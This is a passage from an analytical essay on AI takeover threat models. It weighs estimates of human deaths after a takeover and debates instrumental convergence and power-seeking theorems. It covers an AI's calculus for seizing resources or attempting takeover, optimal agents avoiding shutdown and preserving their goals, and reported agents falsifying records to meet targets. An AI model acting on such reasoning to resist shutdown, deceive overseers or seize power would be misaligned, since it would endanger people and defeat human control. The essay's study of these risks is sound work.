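A commenter replied that the AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person. If each guard ran on 20 watts, like a brain, five guards per person would use another 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. That is a good answer for an AI that already controls the solar system, but a weaker AI would have no guards to spare. Christiano thought that such an AI might kill a lot of people while taking over, perhaps by carrying out threats meant to make governments back down. But it might still need human workers, which would limit how many people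 it could kill without setting itself back.

An AI could lose far more by sparing people if it were competing with another AI. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, the other's industry will double, and the first AI's share of the combined total will fall from a half to a third. Without a rival, the first AI would have lost 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies by pausing. Christiano considered a conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. He thought it less likely that an AI would care nothing for people and kill them incidentally for their resources.

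Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. Another commenter suggested that several AIs might instead agree to divide the universe and leave people out of the negotiations. Such an agreement would end the race, but it would protect people only if at least one of the AIs wanted them protected.

An AI could also have preferences about people or the Earth that have little to do with gaining resources. Christiano says it might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might not like humans very much. Greenblatt adds that training could leave an AI with odd preferences about humans, because humans feature so prominently in the training. He also says an AI might change people so much that they were no longer the same people, which he counts as death but considers fairly unlikely.

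### Estimates of how many people would die

In 2023 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Greenblatt, commenting on the same post, first estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%.

Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that if AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for the largest share of those expected deaths. He thought it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because some other civilisation would reward them for it. He gave a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion.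 After adjusting for AIs that care a lot and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he put the chance that the expansion would kill a high proportion of people at 25%. The remaining deaths come mainly from the takeover itself.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of slight concern. One reader who accepted the basic reasoning put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, most of it from possible trade with aliens. At 12.5%, the middle of that range, slight concern would save people in only about a tenth of takeovers. There is little evidence for either estimate, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

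In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin objects that outcomes between near-total survival and extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this with air crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers and spares the rest. The comparison leaves out intentions, though, since an AI with slight concern for people might build shelters for some of them.

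Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people. Today's models tend to defy people when they lapse into a confused or malicious persona, and Levin expects some future failures to look like that. An AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed and endangered it. If so, people would have little protection even if sparing them took few resources.

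Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these he derives about 89% expected deaths if AI takes over, far above Greenblatt's 50%. The figure follows if takeovers make up only the 29% and the 8%, and if about half of all people die in the 8%:

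(0.29 + 0.5 × 0.08) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On that reading, the calculation leaves out takeovers in which nearly everyone survives, and these account for much of the difference between Levin's estimate and Greenblatt's.

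## What human inefficiency implies for instrumental convergence

Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die assume that AIs have already taken over. The usual reason for expecting them to try is instrumental convergence. Applied to resources, that thesis can mean three different things:

1. Extra resources would be of some use for most goals.
2. Most capable agents would try to get more resources.
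3. Most capable agents would take nearly all the resources they could reach, including those people need to survive.

The paperclip maximiser would take everything, whatever other agents might do, because of how Bostrom and Yudkowsky defined its goal. But nobody intends to build one, and the story is a warning about AI in general only if the last of these claims, the strong thesis, is at least roughly true. The weaker claims are not enough, because a machine can find electricity useful, and even buy more of it, without threatening anyone's survival.

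Bostrom's 2012 definition combines the first two claims. He wrote that certain means would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He points out that a billion dollars would help with most people's goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were certain to escape, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

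Thorstad calls the strong thesis "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and defines it as the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that most agents would like more resources, but slightly weaker than the claim that they would take nearly everything, since a machine could disempower people and still feed them.

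### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the first formal model of the problem in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to test Omohundro's claim that agents would tend to acquire resources. They divided a universe into regions and imagined an agent that adds up how much it values the state of each one. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the total. They proved that if resources from such a region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The result also holds when the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

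Their example is a universe in which every region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit into a permanently useless X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and prefer it that way. The agent's own region reads 0000, and it starts with no energy.

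| Value of a 1 in the people's region, compared with one in the agent's | Agent's region at the end | People's region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 | XXXX |
| A quarter as much | 1111 | XXXX |
| Twice as much | XXX1 | 1111 |

If the agent left the people's region alone, it could make only two 1s in its own region, because it would have to burn one bit for each bit it changed. An agent that cares slightly about the people's region still takes all its resources, and one that cares a lot fills it with 1s, which isn't what the people wanted either. This resembles Soares's later prediction that an AI with slight concern for humans would prefer an improved copy of them.

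The model leaves out most of what might stop a real agent. Burning a bit always works, and nobody fights back. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, and it is never in a hurry because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real agent would know far less, but argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence to ignore people must show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth. They find that implausible because sunlight and living matter make the Earth's surface so rich in energy. But the available energy shows only what an agent could gain, and the main drawback of taking it might be the risk of losing a war.

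The model also assumes that the agent cares very little about people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model is really about how an agent makes trade-offs, and adds little to familiar arguments about them. The strong thesis needs a reason to think that most agents would give people so little weight.

### Why optimal agents keep their options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what would be best for most goals, instead of assuming a particular one. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each giving it some reward, and always follows the policy with the highest total reward.

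Suppose such an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. It cares only about its reward in the long run. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which. The highest reward falls on shutdown in two of the six possible assignments and in the room in the other four, so the room is the better choice for two-thirds of the possible goals. If the room had 99 states, it would be better for 99% of them.

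Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an agent could get from there, across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for shutdown and 2/3 for the room, where the agent can choose the better of two outcomes. Entering the room therefore counts as seeking power, and it is best for most goals. By the same reasoning, most goals would lead an agent playing Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, even if the goal had nothing to do with the game's usual score, because an agent that stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes.

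None of this involves taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources in ways that leave others with less. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

Their theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many less demanding ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theorems predict power-seeking in a trained AI only insofar as what the AI has learned to do optimises the reward it was trained on.

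### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow also starts from ignorance about the agent's goal but reaches a less alarming result. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If it wants to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, it might dislike stopping to turn humanity into computers. Gallow proves that in a single choice between any two actions, such as taking more resources or not, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

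Some biases appear when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions. It is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes and so tends to be middling. A certain outcome is more often very good or very bad, so Sia's best option is more likely to be a certain one. Sia is also more likely to choose actions that give it more choices later and, in many situations, to keep its current desires.

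Suppose that changing Sia's desires would lead to one known result, while keeping them would let Sia choose between two others. If the values of all three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better for Sia two-thirds of the time, for the same reason that Turner and colleagues' agent usually prefers the room.

Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources or even towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so Sia is more likely to play. An action can also be unlikely despite a bias towards it. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

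The result depends heavily on treating Sia's desire for each possible world as independent of its desire for any other. Under most goals anyone would recognise, these desires are related. An agent that wants paperclips prefers every world with more of them, so resources that make paperclips would help it across a huge number of worlds. Gallow has accepted that his way of assigning probabilities is the right target for objections, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead, since the thesis is supposed to hold when we know nothing about the agent's desires. In another comment, he could not say whether Sia would lean towards power-seeking plans overall, because there are more of them but their results are harder to predict.

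### Whether the arguments reach the strong thesis

Thorstad's 2026 paper concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strong thesis. The main informal argument is that people will deploy AIs with the wrong goals, and that such AIs would probably disempower humanity. But a machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal and be harmless. The argument works only if the machines care far too little about people, or so much about something else that it outweighs the harm of disempowering them.

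Existing examples of misdirected training fall well short of this. In one, researchers trained a simple program to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge would go wrong so crudely. To illustrate, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

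That is better evidence of a language model's knowledge than of its behaviour under pressure. Li and colleagues found that agents falsified records to meet workplace targets, though those models could presumably have explained why it was wrong. But falsifying records is very different from disempowering humanity, so neither piece of evidence is conclusive.

Thorstad objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues show that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, which matters mainly if an agent is already doing something terrible. He also objects that the theorems rely on counting states. To test this, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 100 states, agents would prefer it to the two-state room for 100 out of every 102 goals, or 98%. Either we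 could easily remove the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, we can infer little about what an agent would want from the number of states, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

The last objection is that real goals don't come from randomly rearranging the values placed on outcomes. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would not make crime any more likely either. The same might be true of an AI with reasonable training.

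The disagreement is then about how well training works. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AIs will seek power. But they present this alongside separate claims that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones and that existing methods of preventing this have an uninspiring record.

### Tarsney's defence

The best recent defence of instrumental convergence, Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is modest. It defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. Resources such as money, energy and computing might widen that range in every direction, so the agent could improve its chances of getting whatever it wanted. Tarsney proves that an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly choose to have such a resource, unless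 it doesn't care what happens. It will also accept a risk to get the resource, if the risk is small enough.

This gives good support to the claim that resources are useful, and some support to the claim that agents would seek them. Tarsney concedes that calling any real resource useful for every goal is quite an idealisation, and that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

There is also no general way to rank such choices by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another raises one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the rest at 8.3% each. The table gives each agent's chance of an outcome it likes.

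| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 11% | 25% |

So without knowing something about the agent's goal, we can't predict which kind of power it would choose.

Tarsney's argument comes closest to the strong thesis when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or expected to lose a great deal by seeking it. The argument supports a much weaker conclusion in a world where many powerful agents hold one another in check.

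The better an agent's peaceful prospects, the higher its chance of success must be before a takeover is worth attempting. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, a failed one is worth 0, and carrying on peacefully is worth *b*. The agent should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than *b*. If *b* is 0.95, it needs a chance of more than 95%, but if *b* is 0.01, anything above 1% is enough.

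Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, similarly points out that the classic arguments rely heavily on takeover being very easy, and that the agent's trade-offs become much more complicated if it isn't. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, is less worried than most because taking over violently has its own drawbacks. Another commenter expects AIs to put almost no value on the peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

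Seeking power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Energy is different, because two agents can't both use the same joule. But this gives them a reason for conflict only when there isn't enough energy for everyone's plans.

Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals. The defence still answers one demand critics make, that the strong thesis should hold for most agents. Even odds that the first superintelligence would seek power over people would be reason enough to worry.

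### Which assumptions human inefficiency affects

The strong thesis rests on several assumptions, and facts about human inefficiency bear on only some of them.

| Assumption | Relevant fact about people | Effect of that fact on the strong thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra resources always help | A human brain runs on 20 watts, and many people stop seeking more once they have enough | Weakens it slightly |
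| Taking resources costs little compared with the gain | People use about 24 times as much energy as their bodies run on | Supports it slightly while the agent is confined to the Earth, then leaves it alone |
| Machines can replace people | Feeding a person takes land that could power several machines | Supports it once machines can do the person's work |
| The agent's goal leaves people out | None | Leaves it alone |
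| The agent maximises | People are intelligent but do not maximise | Leaves it alone |

Since a brain needs so little energy, an agent with a fixed amount of thinking to do might eventually have no use for more energy. Extra options can also have drawbacks. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to choose from, and that having more options than others can cause resentment. But people use more than the 20 watts their brains need, or even the 100 watts their whole bodies need, because they have found many other uses for energy. An agent with an open-ended goal would presumably find some too.

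*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI would choose the least costly means of getting resources, which could include stealing people's property. Whether theft would be least costly depends on how well people could defend their property, and wasteful people may guard their power stations as well as thrifty people do. Waste affects how much there is to steal. That might give a machine still competing for power stations more reason to steal, but it would hardly matter to a machine that had the whole output of the Sun.

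Human inefficiency supports the strong thesis most clearly on whether machines would replace people. People would fail the upkeep test once machines could do their work using only the power that could be generated on the farmland that feeds them. However, the test does not show when such machines will exist.

We cannot infer a machine's goal from how much energy humans use. A machine whose goal included people's welfare would have reason to supply the energy that keeps them alive, however little thinking they did. If its goal left them out, being efficient would not save them, because even 8 billion people living on one watt each would use enough energy to make the steel for 400,000 paperclips a second.

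*Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum essay, argues that most minds able to run a paperclip factory would run it just well enough to pass their makers' test. After that, they might shut down or do something unrelated. The essay cites people as a partial example of minds that don't maximise. Some people pursue money, but they haven't filled the universe with it because it is only a small part of what motivates them.

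One critic replied that a mind can be dangerous without being a maximiser. Planning backwards from futures it prefers is enough, because it could then notice that power makes more of those futures possible. Another pointed out that people don't pick AIs at random and will choose programs that achieve things. The essay's author answered that a machine could understand that destroying the Earth would yield more paperclips and still not do it. A chess program that searches only chess moves can plan brilliantly, and its plans will never include stealing a computer.

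Humans are intelligent and don't maximise, so an intelligent agent need not maximise. Defenders of the strong thesis can accept this and still expect companies to build agents that do. Who is right therefore depends on how people design and train AI, which we can't infer from human behaviour.

### An AI with a bounded goal

Suppose an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gallow uses this case to show that acquiring resources can be irrational even when they would be useful. The AI could spend a decade building faster vehicles, but that would delay the milk. Extra resources would help if the AI got them instantly, but it has no reason to seek them.

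The deadline makes this case easy. Suppose instead that an agent in the bit universe has no deadline, its own region already reads 1110, and it doesn't care about the people's region, which reads 1010. It needs one unit of energy to reach 1111, so it burns one of the people's bits and has no use for the other three. The strong thesis therefore fails, because the agent has no reason to take everything. But nothing protects the remaining bits, and if the agent were unsure whether its own region read 1111, it might burn them to check, unless checking had some downside it cared about.

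Human inefficiency gives an AI no reason to replace people once it has finished its task. Such an AI has no more thinking to do, so it gains nothing from better thinkers. Its own efficiency protects people, because it can finish the task with fewer resources.

### An AI that depends on human industry

An AI that still relied on people for its chips and repairs would find resources useful and probably want more of them, but taking everything would destroy the economy that kept it running, as Neyer argued. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people while trade was the easiest way to get resources from them, but they expect this to last only until the agent is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power would not yet apply to an AI that still depended on people.

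Suppose trading with people is worth 20 units to the AI, and seizing everything would be worth 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed. An AI that values each unit equally should attempt the seizure only if its chance of success is above 20%. If people did twice as much useful work for the same upkeep, trade might be worth 40, and the AI would need a chance above 40%. In this example, human inefficiency supports the strong thesis because it lowers the chance of success the AI needs before it would attempt the seizure. A patient AI might well wait for much better odds, since it could trade now and still seize everything later.

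At first, an AI's chance of successfully seizing resources matters more than the value of trading with humans. If it needed human technicians for repairs, it would have almost no chance of keeping what it had taken, however wasteful those technicians were.
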